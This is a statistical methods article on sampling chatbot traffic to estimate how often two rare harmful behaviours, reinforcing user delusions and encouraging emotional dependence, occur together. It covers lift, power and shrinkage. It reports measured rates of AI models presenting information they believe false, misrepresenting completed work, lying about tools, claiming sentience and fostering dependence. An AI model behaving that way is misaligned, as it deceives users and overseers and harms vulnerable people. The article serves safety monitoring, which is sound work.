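# Sampling deployment traffic to estimate how often two rare harmful AI behaviours occur together

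## What a joint rate is and what has to be decided before sampling

Companies that run AI chatbots continue to check them after release by sampling conversations, having a person or another AI model look for unwanted behaviour in each one, and estimating how common that behaviour is. This usually gives a rate for a single behaviour. A joint rate is the share of conversations (or of single replies, or of users) for which two behaviours both occur. Its value depends on several choices that the investigator makes before drawing the sample.

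*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracks in ChatGPT conversations. "Mental Health" covers replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "Emotional Reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. Each appeared in fewer than one in a thousand replies, and the paper does not report how often the two appeared together.

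The joint rate is worth estimating because the two behaviours may reinforce each other. A chatbot that confirms a belief which a user's friends and family reject may become the only listener the user trusts, and a user who has stopped talking to friends and family hears fewer objections to the belief. If so, the two behaviours should occur together more often than we would expect from their separate rates.

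### The four-cell table

Suppose that a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations, that it reinforces a delusion in 1% of them and encourages dependence in 1%, and that the two behaviours are independent. (Real rates are lower, but 1% keeps the arithmetic easy.) Of the 10,000 conversations in which it reinforces a delusion, it will also encourage dependence in 1%, or 100. The other cells follow by subtraction.

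| | Encourages dependence | Does not encourage dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforces a delusion** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| **Does not reinforce a delusion** | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The joint rate is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The marginal rate of a behaviour is the share of conversations in which it occurs, whether or not the other does. Here both marginal rates are 1%, calculated from the totals in the margins of the table.

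Two further numbers measure association. Lift is the joint rate divided by the product of the marginal rates:

lift = 0.0001 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01) = 1

The odds ratio multiplies the "both" cell by the "neither" cell and divides by the product of the two "one only" cells:

odds ratio = (100 × 980,100) ÷ (9,900 × 9,900) = 1

A value of 1 means no association on either measure. If the marginal rates stay at 1% but the "both" cell holds 500 conversations, the "one only" cells fall to 9,500 each and the "neither" cell rises to 980,500. The joint rate is then 0.05%, the lift is 5 and the odds ratio is about 5.4. Lift is easier to interpret. Here it means that 5% of conversations with a reinforced delusion also contain encouragement of dependence, compared with 1% of all conversations.

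Both versions of the table have the same marginal totals. With 1% for each behaviour, the "both" cell could hold anything from 0 to 10,000 conversations, so a joint rate cannot be calculated from two separately published rates. Somebody has to label the same conversations for both behaviours and count the overlap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) notes in a footnote that some users and messages show more than one kind of risk, such as self-harm and emotional reliance, but does not give the size of the overlap.

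Lift also has a ceiling of 1 divided by the larger marginal rate, which matters when comparing pairs of behaviours. If the larger rate is 1%, lift cannot exceed 100. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, and found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The lift between that behaviour and any other in those messages could not exceed about 4.7, however strongly the two were linked. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and some kinds of selective sampling that distort lift leave it unchanged.

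Overlapping definitions alone can put cases in the "both" cell. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study that tests language models on simulated users, treats emotional dependence as one of three delusional themes. In this theme, the simulated user believes that the relationship with the chatbot is real and that nobody else understands them. A single sentence affirming that relationship could meet both of the definitions in OpenAI's list. Counting the reply as a joint case would be correct under those definitions, but it would provide no evidence about whether one behaviour contributes to the other.

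An investigator can check whether two behaviours are distinct by looking for clear examples of each without the other. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots reinforce one-sided emotional attachment, gives such examples for attachment and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that agrees with a false mathematical claim is sycophantic without reinforcing attachment, while a model that presses for a closer bond than the user asked for reinforces attachment without being sycophantic. If the investigator cannot come up with similar examples for a chosen pair, the two labels probably describe one behaviour, and a high lift between them is to be expected.

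### Turn, conversation or user

The counts in the table could be of turns (single replies by the chatbot), whole conversations, or users followed over weeks or months, and the choice changes what the joint rate measures.

Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are broadcasting their thoughts, and the chatbot agrees. Twenty replies later in the same conversation, it tells the user that they don't need anyone else to talk to. No single reply shows both behaviours, so counting by turn gives two separate events, while counting by conversation gives one joint occurrence. If the later remark had come three weeks afterwards in a new chat, only counting by user would have given a joint occurrence.

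Published studies use different units. Williams and colleagues label only the final reply in each sampled piece of conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and used the conversation as their unit because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week. For signs of heightened emotional attachment, the figures were 0.03% and 0.15%. These are signs shown by users, not behaviours of the model, but counting weekly users instead of messages makes the figure five to seven times higher.

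The change can be far larger in a group selected for having had problems. In the logs of Moore and colleagues, 21.2% of chatbot messages falsely claimed sentience, and 18 of the 19 logs contained at least one such message. A user-level table for that group has only one user in the "does not" row, which caps the lift at 19/18, or about 1.06. Two behaviours could therefore be strongly associated at the message level and still show almost no association at the user level.

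If the suspected feedback is slow, the user is probably the right unit, because a single conversation may contain only half of the pattern. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 real-world reports. Among those that gave durations, the median was 12 months of chatbot use and 4 months of symptoms. OpenAI, describing its work on recognising context in sensitive conversations, notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages and become clear only over time.

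Longer units are also more likely to contain both behaviours by chance. In the 1% example, if everything is independent, a user with 50 conversations has about a 39% chance of encountering a given behaviour at least once, and so about a 16% chance of encountering both. Uneven use also produces a lift by itself. If half of all users have one conversation and the other half have 50, the user-level lift is about 1.9, because heavy users have more chances to encounter each behaviour. A user-level analysis therefore has to compare people with similar amounts of use, and a conversation-level analysis has to compare conversations of similar length.

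### The frame, the weights and the grader

The sampling frame is the traffic from which units can be drawn. According to Statistics Canada's manual *Survey Methods and Practices*, the frame determines which population the survey covers, and the conclusions apply only to that population. For example, the findings of a telephone survey that leaves out unlisted numbers don't apply to the people who have them.

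A sampling frame built from chat logs can leave out relevant conversations. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow their data to be used for improving models. They excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with a file attached. These exclusions are defensible, and the paper states them openly. But if a user keeps their most private conversations in temporary chats, those conversations are missing from the table, and a larger sample from the same frame would not add them. The frame also covers a limited period. Sharma and colleagues drew their main sample from about one week of December 2025, which suits a rate per conversation but could not have shown a pattern that takes months to develop.

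Each unit in the frame has a known chance of entering the sample, called its inclusion probability. Its design weight is 1 divided by that probability. Statistics Canada's *Sampling and Weighting Technical Report, Census of Population, 2016* gives the example of a unit with a one-in-four chance of selection, which gets a weight of 4 and so represents itself and three others.

Weights matter when units have unequal chances of selection. The survey manual gives the example of a population of 1,000 units in two groups, one of 250 and one of 750, with 50 units drawn from each. Each unit in the small group has a one-in-five chance of selection and a weight of 5, while each unit in the large group has a one-in-fifteen chance and a weight of 15. If the sample contains two joint cases from the small group and one from the large group, the raw share is 3 in 100, or 3%, but the weighted estimate is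 (2 × 5) + (1 × 15) = 25 cases in 1,000, or 2.5%. To calculate the lift or the odds ratio, the investigator weights all four cells in the same way.

Selection chances can be unequal without anyone planning it, usually because the unit drawn differs from the unit counted. If every user message has the same small chance of selection, a conversation with 40 user messages is about 40 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. This doesn't bias a rate per turn, but estimating a rate per conversation from the same sample requires giving long conversations less weight, and therefore knowing how many user messages each one had.

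The last thing to settle is the grader, the person or language model that decides whether a sampled unit shows a behaviour. The text given to the grader should match the unit. Moore and colleagues gave their grader, a version of Google's Gemini, one message and the three before it. It scored each match from 0 to 10. Most behaviours counted as present at a score of 7 or more, but some, including the codes concerning harm, required at least 9. Changing either cut-off would have moved units between cells of any table built from the labels. An investigator who sees the overlap first can pick cut-offs that raise or lower the lift, so the plan should set them before sampling.

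### How often, more than chance, and in which order

A person who suspects that reinforced delusions and encouraged dependence feed each other has three things to find out, and each takes different data.

The joint rate, which is how often both behaviours occur together, measures the scale of the problem. Estimating it requires labels for both behaviours on the same units, sampled with known inclusion probabilities. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, even a joint rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 conversations a day. That would justify attention even if the behaviours overlapped only by chance.

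Whether the overlap exceeds chance bears on the suspicion that one behaviour contributes to the other. Checking this takes all four cells of the table, because the joint cases alone provide no baseline. A lift close to 1, from a sample large enough to have found a higher one, would count against the suspicion. The nearest published figures are in Microsoft's *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which applied detectors for eight risky behaviours, including claiming consciousness and reinforcing attachment, to 6,237 replies in 705 conversations. For each of the seven behaviours with enough detections, other risky behaviours appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as their marginal rates would predict. The conversations came from people who had reported harm, the same study population as the logs of Moore and colleagues, so these lifts may not hold for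 ordinary traffic.

A shared setting can produce a high lift even when neither behaviour affects the other. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software. Suppose, in the running example, that both behaviours occur only in personal conversations, which make up a tenth of traffic, and that within them each behaviour has a rate of 10% and is independent of the other. The overall marginal rates are still 1%, but the "both" cell now holds 1,000 conversations instead of the 100 expected by chance, a lift of 10. Within personal conversations alone, the lift would be 1. This adjustment works for causes that the logs record, such as topic. A user's distress before the first message is harder to adjust for, and it could plausibly contribute to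 both behaviours.

The table cannot show which behaviour came first, however many conversations it holds. Lift and the odds ratio stay the same when the two behaviours swap places, so neither indicates direction. Determining order requires the position or time of each event. Moore and colleagues looked at short stretches of messages and found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages.

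The order of the two behaviours matters because a cause has to come before its effect, and because it affects where a developer would intervene. If encouragement of dependence usually follows a reinforced delusion, correcting the delusional replies might prevent both. But the influence may run in both directions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs, and that the strongest influence sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. In a loop like that, the behaviour that appears first in a log may not have come first, because the other may have occurred before the log began.

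## Theory: how much traffic is needed to detect co-occurrence above chance

Suppose an investigator labels a large sample of chatbot replies and finds one that both reinforces a delusion and encourages dependence. Whether this is evidence of an association depends on how many such replies would be expected if the two behaviours were independent. For rare behaviours, that number is often far below one, so a single joint case can be statistically significant. However, a sample of several hundred thousand replies will probably miss an association unless it is very strong.

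### The test for one pair

Let N be the number of turns in the sample, and pA and pB the marginal rates of the two behaviours. If the behaviours are independent, the expected number of joint turns is

E = N × pA × pB

The actual number of joint turns varies from sample to sample. Because each turn has only a tiny chance of showing both behaviours, this number closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly k joint turns is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!. With a lift of L, the joint rate is L times what it would be under independence, so the mean rises from E to L × E. *Probabilistic approaches for investigating species co-occurrence from presence-absence maps* (Chang et al., 2023) presents a test of this kind for pairs of tree species, where N is the number of squares in a grid laid over a forest plot.

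The investigator first finds the critical count, which is the smallest number of joint turns that has at most a 5% chance of being reached or exceeded if the two behaviours are independent. The power is the probability of reaching that count when the lift is L. Investigators conventionally aim for a power of 80%, and the smallest lift that gives this power is the minimum detectable lift.

Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI released in March 2026, reinforced delusions in 5.2 of every 100,000 turns of traffic and encouraged dependence in 32.1. Their sample had about 700,000 labelled turns, one from each conversation. The results below are calculated from these two marginal rates, not measured.

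E = 700,000 × 0.000052 × 0.000321 ≈ 0.0117

If the two behaviours were independent, an investigator would need about 86 samples of this size to expect one joint turn. The probability of at least one joint turn in a single sample is 1 − e^(−0.0117), or about 1.2%. This is below 5%, so the critical count is 1, meaning that a single joint turn would be significant.

But the sample has to contain that joint turn. For a power of 80%, the probability of at least one must be 0.8:

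1 − e^(−L × E) = 0.8, so L × E = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and L ≈ 138

A lift of 138 would mean that 4.4% of the turns that reinforce a delusion also encourage dependence, compared with 0.03% of all turns. This is possible, since lift for this pair can reach about 3,100, but it is about nine times the highest lift that Akpinar and colleagues found. Their lifts ranged from 3.6 to 15.3. The GPT-5.4 sample would have 16% power if the true lift were 15.3, and 4% power if it were 3.6.

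The next table gives the traffic needed for 80% power at a chosen lift, using the same two marginal rates.

| Lift to detect | Joint turns expected by chance | Critical count | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 15 | 543 million |
| 5 | 1.1 | 4 | 66 million |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2 | 18 million |
| 50 | 0.032 | 1 | 1.9 million |
| 138 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.7 million |

A larger sample can lower power, because the number of joint turns needed for significance must be a whole number. At about 3.1 million turns, E, the number of joint turns expected by chance, passes 0.051, and significance then requires two joint turns instead of one. For a lift of 31, this cuts power from about 80% to about 47%, and power recovers only as the sample grows further. An investigator should therefore calculate power at the planned sample size rather than assume that a slightly larger sample has more.

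So much traffic is needed because E depends on the product of two small rates. If both behaviours become ten times rarer, the same lift takes a hundred times as much traffic to detect. Detecting a lift of 2 takes about 91,000 conversations when each behaviour has a rate of 1%, and about 9.1 million when each has a rate of 0.1%. Studies of one behaviour need far less. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a halving of a 1% harm rate between two models takes about 3,679 prompts per model. Even so, none of the eight test suites it examined had 80% power at that rate.

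The same work distinguishes power from the ability to put an upper limit on a rate. If the 700,000 GPT-5.4 turns contained no joint case, an investigator could be 95% confident that the joint rate was below about 0.43 per 100,000 turns. That limit might reassure somebody concerned with scale, but it would still be compatible with any lift up to about 256.

Co-occurrence is much easier to detect when both behaviours are common. *EduWild* (2026) examined 900 conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up for their students. The chatbots skipped required steps in 484 conversations, failed to set expectations in 301, and did both in 232. If the two behaviours were statistically independent, we would expect both in about 162 conversations. The lift is therefore only 1.4, but the excess of 70 conversations is about ten standard deviations if the conversations are independent of one another.

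For behaviours this common, the Poisson distribution is a poor approximation and Fisher's exact test is better. It holds the total count of each behaviour fixed and calculates how often random pairing would give at least the observed overlap. In a simulation by Chang et al., two positively associated species each occupied about 46 of 400 grid squares. The Poisson test detected the association in 9.8% of 500 runs, and a test with fixed totals detected it in 15.4%. The two methods agree when both behaviours are very rare. With totals of 36 and 225 turns out of 700,000, roughly what the GPT-5.4 rates imply, Fisher's test also gives a 1.2% probability of at least one joint turn.

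### Testing many pairs

Williams and colleagues track 20 behaviours, which makes 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. If an investigator tests every pair at the 5% level and none is truly associated, on average 9 or 10 will appear significant by chance. To guard against this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair is tested at the 0.026% level.

One joint turn of reinforced delusion and encouraged dependence is no longer significant at the corrected level, because its probability under independence is 1.2%. Two joint turns are significant, with a probability of about 0.007%, so the critical count is 2. For an 80% chance of finding at least two, the expected number of joint turns must be about 3.0, which requires a lift of about 256. One joint turn is not enough for any of the 190 pairs. Even for the two rarest behaviours, unsafe help with self-harm and remarks by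 the model that it is under evaluation, the probability of a joint turn under independence is 0.057%, which is still above the corrected level.

Smaller lifts can be detected when both behaviours are more common. In 322 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 presented information as true despite reasoning that it was not, and in 259 it misrepresented having completed its work. For this pair, E is 5.8, the critical count after correction is 17, and the minimum detectable lift is about 3.5. The same sample can therefore be informative about some pairs and nearly useless for others, and a list of "significant pairs" will over-represent common behaviours regardless of the real associations.

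The choice of test matters more after the Bonferroni correction than before it. The chi-squared test that many statistics packages offer for a four-cell table relies on an approximation that fails when an expected count is very small. For one joint turn where 0.0117 are expected, it gives a probability of about 6 in a million, even with the usual continuity correction, but the true figure is about 1.2 in 100. At the Bonferroni level, the test would therefore count a single joint turn as significant, and would do so by chance about 44 times as often as the correction is supposed to allow. At the 5% level, by contrast, Chang et al. found the test too cautious for rare species. It wrongly found an association in only 2% of simulations when each species occupied about 19 of 400 squares.

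The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict correction. It limits the expected share of false findings among the pairs declared significant, rather than the chance of any false finding, which helps when many pairs are truly associated. *Patient stratification and identification of adverse event correlations* (Roitmann, Eriksson and Brunak, 2014) used it to test 707,455 pairs of possible drug side effects in the records of 2,347 patients at a Danish mental health centre. But no correction can make up for having too few cases, and 48% of the side effects occurred in only one patient.

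Another approach is to drop the rarest items. To gain statistical power, *Cancer type-dependent genetic interactions between cancer driver alterations*, a study of 3,164 tumours, kept only the genetic changes found in at least 2% of samples. The same rule would remove every behaviour on the GPT-5.4 list, because the most frequent one has a rate of 0.32%. For an investigator interested in one pair, the most effective step is to name that pair before looking at the data. No correction is then needed, and the minimum detectable lift falls from 256 back to 138.

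### Fewer joint cases than chance

Two behaviours can also occur together less often than expected by chance. For example, a chatbot that goes along with a user's delusion might tend to urge them to talk to their family about it, which is the opposite of encouraging dependence. A developer would want to know this, but a negative association is much harder to detect than a positive one.

The lowest possible count is zero, so a sample can be evidence of avoidance only if zero would be surprising under independence. The probability of zero joint turns is e^(−E), which falls to 5% when E = ln 20, or about 3.0. With the GPT-5.4 rates for reinforced delusions and encouraged dependence, reaching that value of E takes about 180 million turns. In the sample of 700,000, independence would produce zero joint turns 98.8% of the time, so finding none would be almost no evidence of avoidance.

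Even 180 million turns would be enough to detect co-occurrence below chance only if the two behaviours practically never occurred together. If they occurred together half as often as chance predicts (a lift of 0.5), a sample of that size would have only a 22% chance of containing no turns with both behaviours. Detecting a lift of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 1.2 billion turns, more than twice the traffic needed to detect a lift of 2.

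Only 6 of the 190 pairs in the GPT-5.4 sample have an expected count of at least 3, the minimum needed to detect that two behaviours co-occur less often than chance predicts. These are the pairs among four frequent behaviours: inventing facts, concealing uncertainty, lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. A Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to about 8.2, which none of the pairs reach.

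Microbiologists have the same difficulty, because most of the species in a sample of soil or gut bacteria are rare. In *Rarity of microbial species*, Cougoul, Bailly and colleagues (2019) calculated which pairs of species could reach significance at the 5% level if their overlap were as extreme as possible. They used tables of presence and absence, with species frequencies modelled on real microbial communities. For more than half of all pairs, and more than 90% when rare species dominated, no negative association could have been significant. With more than 50 samples, fewer than 10% of pairs were untestable for both positive and negative associations.

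Collecting more samples left more pairs untestable for negative association, because each batch brought in more rare species. A chatbot developer might see the same effect when adding finely divided categories to its list of behaviours. For a fixed pair, more data always helps eventually. Cougoul and colleagues suggest removing untestable pairs before the analysis. This would shorten a search for negative associations considerably, but it would remove no pairs from a search for positive associations in the GPT-5.4 sample, where all 190 are testable. Even the rarest behaviour there appears in about 15 turns, and two joint turns would be enough to detect a positive association.

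A testable association may still be unlikely to be detected. *Sample size considerations for species co-occurrence models* (Cowans, Bonet Bigata and Sutherland, 2025) simulated surveys in which observers sometimes overlook an animal that is present. When observers rarely overlooked animals, the model consistently detected strong co-occurrence with more than 200 survey sites. It never consistently detected weak co-occurrence, even with 2,980 sites. The estimated strength of the association was also badly biased below 100 sites, and when observers often overlooked animals, the bias persisted up to somewhere between 400 and 1,000 sites. The model still predicted fairly well which sites each species occupied. Similarly, a sample of chatbot traffic can give good estimates of each behaviour's rate but a poor estimate of lift.

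### What counts as chance

So far, we have defined "chance" by assuming that every turn has the same probability of showing a given behaviour. This is rarely true, since both behaviours are more likely in some topics than in others.

Chang et al. created a positive association between two species in simulated forests by placing both at random but making each denser towards the same side of the plot. Neither species affected the other. Their tests correctly detected that the species shared squares more often than independence would predict, but it would have been wrong to conclude that one species helped the other to grow.

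In the earlier example of personal conversations, which made up a tenth of traffic, the lift was 10. In general, if both behaviours occur only in a share s of traffic and are independent within it, their rates there are pA ÷ s and pB ÷ s, so the joint rate over all traffic is

s × (pA ÷ s) × (pB ÷ s) = pA × pB ÷ s

and the pooled lift is 1 ÷ s. If s is 5%, the lift is 20, which is higher than any of the lifts reported by Akpinar and colleagues. A less extreme concentration still matters: if that 5% of traffic contains half the cases of each behaviour, and the other half are spread evenly over the rest, the pooled lift is about 5.3.

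Changes over time have a weaker effect. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often shift from week to week while the same model is in use. If both rates are twice as high in one half of the weeks as in the other, the pooled lift is only 1.11. A shared source of variation produces a large lift only if it strongly affects both behaviours.

The remedy is to calculate the expected count separately within each topic and then add up the results:

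E = sum over topics of (turns in the topic × rate of A in the topic × rate of B in the topic)

Researchers who monitor drug safety use the same kind of sum (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019, *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems*). They divide the reports into groups, calculate the count expected under independence in each group, and add up these counts.

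The adjustment can change whether a result is significant. If all cases of both behaviours in the GPT-5.4 sample came from one topic that made up 5% of the turns, E would rise from 0.0117 to 0.234. The probability of at least one joint turn by chance would then be 21%, so a single joint turn would no longer be significant. The critical count would be 2, and 80% power would require a lift of about 13 within the topic, which corresponds to a pooled lift of 256.

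In an example from cancer research, Canisius, Martens and Wessels (2016), in *A novel independence test for somatic alterations in cancer*, looked for pairs of genetic changes that occur together in 3,386 tumours of 12 types. A standard test, which assumed that a given change was equally likely in every tumour, found 21,627 significant pairs, almost a third of those tested. But some tumours have many genetic changes of all kinds, so any two changes are more likely to coincide in them. The researchers therefore estimated a separate probability for each gene in each tumour, choosing the values so that the expected number of changes matched the observed number for every gene and every tumour. For each pair of genes, they then multiplied the two probabilities within each tumour and added up the products to get the expected overlap.

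With this definition of chance, no pair occurred together significantly often when false discoveries were limited to 1%, and only one did when the limit was relaxed to 3%. An overly cautious test could have given the same result, so the researchers also tried it on 112 pairs of neighbouring genes that tend to change together for a known physical reason. It detected all but one. The adjustment also raised the number of pairs found to occur together less often than chance from 3 to 181. A later study, *Quantitative functional profiling of ERCC2 mutations deciphers cisplatin sensitivity in bladder cancer*, still reports Fisher's exact test alongside the adjusted one, but repeats the warning that Fisher's test finds co-occurrence too easily.

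The chatbot equivalent of a heavily altered tumour is a conversation with many harmful behaviours, perhaps because it is very long or because the user is pushing the model to misbehave. An investigator could use the other labelled behaviours to estimate how prone each conversation is to harmful behaviour, but this would work less well than it did for tumours. Canisius and colleagues had 404 genetic changes to draw on, while most conversations show none of 20 rare behaviours, which leaves little to base an estimate on.

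Adjusting for topic can also hide part of a real link between the two behaviours. Suppose a user asks about physics, the chatbot tells them they have discovered a new law of nature, and the conversation turns to why nobody else understands them. A classifier that reads the whole conversation may label it "personal relationships". If the reinforced delusion caused the change of topic, and the new topic led the chatbot to encourage dependence, then comparing only conversations about relationships hides part of that link.

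Adjusting for topic fails more completely when a topic overlaps with one of the behaviours. If a "delusional conversations" category contains exactly the turns in which the chatbot reinforces a delusion, the behaviour's rate is 100% inside the category and zero outside. The expected joint count then equals the observed count, so the adjusted lift is exactly 1 regardless of how often the two behaviours occur together. Very narrow topics come close to the same result, because the expected count always equals the observed count in a topic with a single turn.

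It is therefore safer to assign topics from what the user wrote before either behaviour occurred, such as the opening message, and to keep the categories broad. The investigator should also report the unadjusted lift so readers can see how much the adjustment removed.

### Shrinking the ratio of observed to expected cases

The sample estimate of lift is the observed joint count n divided by E. This estimate is very unstable when the behaviours are rare. In the GPT-5.4 example, no joint turns would give an estimated lift of 0, while one would give 86. For the two rarest behaviours on the list, a single joint turn would give about 1,750. Ranking the 190 pairs by this ratio will therefore put many pairs that occurred together only once, by chance, at the top.

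Significance tests don't fully solve this problem, because a test does not by itself distinguish a large departure from independence from a small one (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011, *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*). In a big enough sample, a lift of 1.05 will be significant but probably of no practical interest.

The solution used in monitoring drug interactions is to add a small number, usually 0.5, to both the observed and the expected count:

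log2((n + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5))

On the base-2 logarithmic scale, 0 means no association, 1 means twice as many cases as expected, and −1 means half as many. With one joint turn, the adjustment lowers the ratio inside the brackets from 86 to about 2.9 (1.5 ÷ 0.512) in the GPT-5.4 example, and from 1,750 to about 3.0 for the two rarest behaviours. With no joint turns in the GPT-5.4 example, the ratio is 0.98, which is sensible for a sample with almost no information. The adjustment has less effect as the counts grow. With 50 cases observed and 10 expected, the ratio is 4.8 instead of 5.

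*Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model for drug‐drug interaction data mining* gives a Bayesian interpretation of the added 0.5. The observed count n follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × E, where λ is the unknown lift. Before seeing the data, the investigator assumes that λ follows a gamma distribution (a flexible curve over positive numbers) with both parameters equal to 0.5, and therefore a mean of 1. Given the data, λ follows a gamma distribution with parameters n + 0.5 and E + 0.5, and its mean is the shrunk ratio. The starting assumption has the same effect as having already observed half a joint case where half was expected. Noguchi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective basis for choosing 0.5 over another value.

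By convention, a pair counts as a signal only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the logarithm is above 0. When E is close to zero, a signal requires three joint cases, which raises the minimum detectable lift in the GPT-5.4 example to about 366. Calculating the interval directly shows that three cases are enough, although RDocumentation, a site with manuals for the statistical language R, describes the rule as a count above three. A common approximate formula for the interval gives a signal at two. Investigators should choose the formula in advance, because it determines the result when counts are this low.

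Jung and Jung (2024), in *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*, measured how often the shrunk ratio goes wrong. They simulated databases with 10 million reports involving neither of two drugs, 100,000 for each drug alone and 10,000 for both together, and repeated each scenario 3,000 times. In the simplest scenarios with a true interaction, neither drug had an effect by itself:

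| Average cases observed | Average cases expected | Share of true interactions detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 6.0 | 2.1 | 58% |
| 51 | 13 | 100% |

These figures are probably too favourable for very rare events, because Jung and Jung added one to every simulated count of joint cases to avoid zeros. Without it, the true average in the first row would be 0.5 cases, and most of the simulated databases would contain none.

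When there was no interaction, the method gave a false signal in 0.1% to 5.5% of simulations in one set of scenarios, but in up to 18.8% in another. The difference came largely from the definition of "no interaction". In the method, it means that the extra risks of the two drugs add up. In the scenarios with the most false signals, it meant that the risks multiply, so the joint count exceeded the number predicted by adding the risks.

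This ambiguity arises because the drug problem involves a three-way table of drug one, drug two and the side effect, and the expected count has to allow for each drug's separate effect. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, an analysis of reports on two cancer drugs, found that sepsis was no more frequent than expected with the combination if risks are assumed to multiply, but more frequent than expected if they are assumed to add. Of 79 side effects, only 47 kept the same classification under the shrunk ratio.

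Two chatbot behaviours form a two-way table, in which the expected count under independence is N × pA × pB. The shrinkage formula still applies, but Jung and Jung's error rates do not, so an investigator should run new simulations with realistic chatbot rates. Roitmann and colleagues studied patients with two side effects, which is closer in form to this problem. They added 1 instead of 0.5 to each count, which pulls estimates from small counts further towards no association, and also required each pair to pass Fisher's exact test.

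### Several conversations from one user

The Poisson calculation assumes the sampled units are independent, but conversations with the same person usually aren't. A user who believes the chatbot is a trapped spirit is likely to bring this up again the next day, so another conversation with that user adds less information than a conversation with someone new.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect. If every user contributes m conversations, it is

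design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two conversations from the same user are than two from different users. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Moore and colleagues studied logs of 4,761 conversations from 19 people, an average of about 251 each. If ρ is 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 250 × 0.05, or about 13.5, and the 4,761 conversations carry about as much information as 350 independent ones. The true loss is probably greater, because the formula assumes that each user has the same number of conversations, and real use is uneven. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be 19, the number of people.

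The same applies to replies within a conversation. Akpinar and colleagues found that risky behaviours persisted from one reply to the next far more often than expected if replies were independent, so a test that treats their 6,237 replies as independent would make its result look more certain than it is.

In a uniform sample from a service with a very large number of users, most people contribute only one turn and the design effect is close to 1. But the design effect is an average, and the joint cases may still come from a handful of heavy users. In the GPT-5.4 example, the critical count after the Bonferroni correction is 2 because two joint turns have a probability of only 0.007% under independence. If both can come from the same user, that probability could be much closer to the 1.2% for a single joint turn, because a user who produces one is likely to produce another. Sampling at most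 one turn from each user avoids this, although the investigator then has to weight each turn by the number of turns that user had in the traffic. Where that isn't possible, the investigator should report how many different users produced the joint cases alongside the count.

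## Uniform random samples of live traffic

In a uniform random sample, every unit in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. The design weights are therefore equal, and the share of sampled units that show both behaviours is an unbiased estimate of the joint rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from very large uniform samples. OpenAI sampled single ChatGPT turns, and Anthropic sampled whole Claude conversations. Both companies labelled each unit for several behaviours, but neither published a joint rate for two model behaviours.

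### OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT turns

Williams and colleagues wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave before OpenAI released it. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, deleted everything after each one, and had the new model write the next reply. After the release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the two sets of rates. Only the post-release sample consists of replies that users actually received, so it is the one to use for estimating a joint rate in live traffic.

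The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, all from two weeks in March, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each had about 200,000. A version of GPT-5 graded the final reply in each conversation against 20 definitions of misbehaviour.

The sampling frame also excludes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and every ChatGPT model except the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. If people who confide in ChatGPT mostly use its other models, the sample contains few of their conversations.

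The table gives the GPT-5.4 rates for nine of the 20 behaviours. The last two columns are calculated from those rates and a sample size of 700,000. The ranges account only for sampling error, not grading errors.

| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 turns | Approximate cases in the sample | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents information as true despite reasoning that it is not | 322.3 | 2,256 | 309–336 |
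| Misrepresents having completed its work | 259.1 | 1,814 | 247–271 |
| Lies about tools | 206.8 | 1,448 | 196–218 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 444 | 58–70 |
| Encourages dependence | 32.1 | 225 | 28–37 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 34.5 | 242 | 30–39 |
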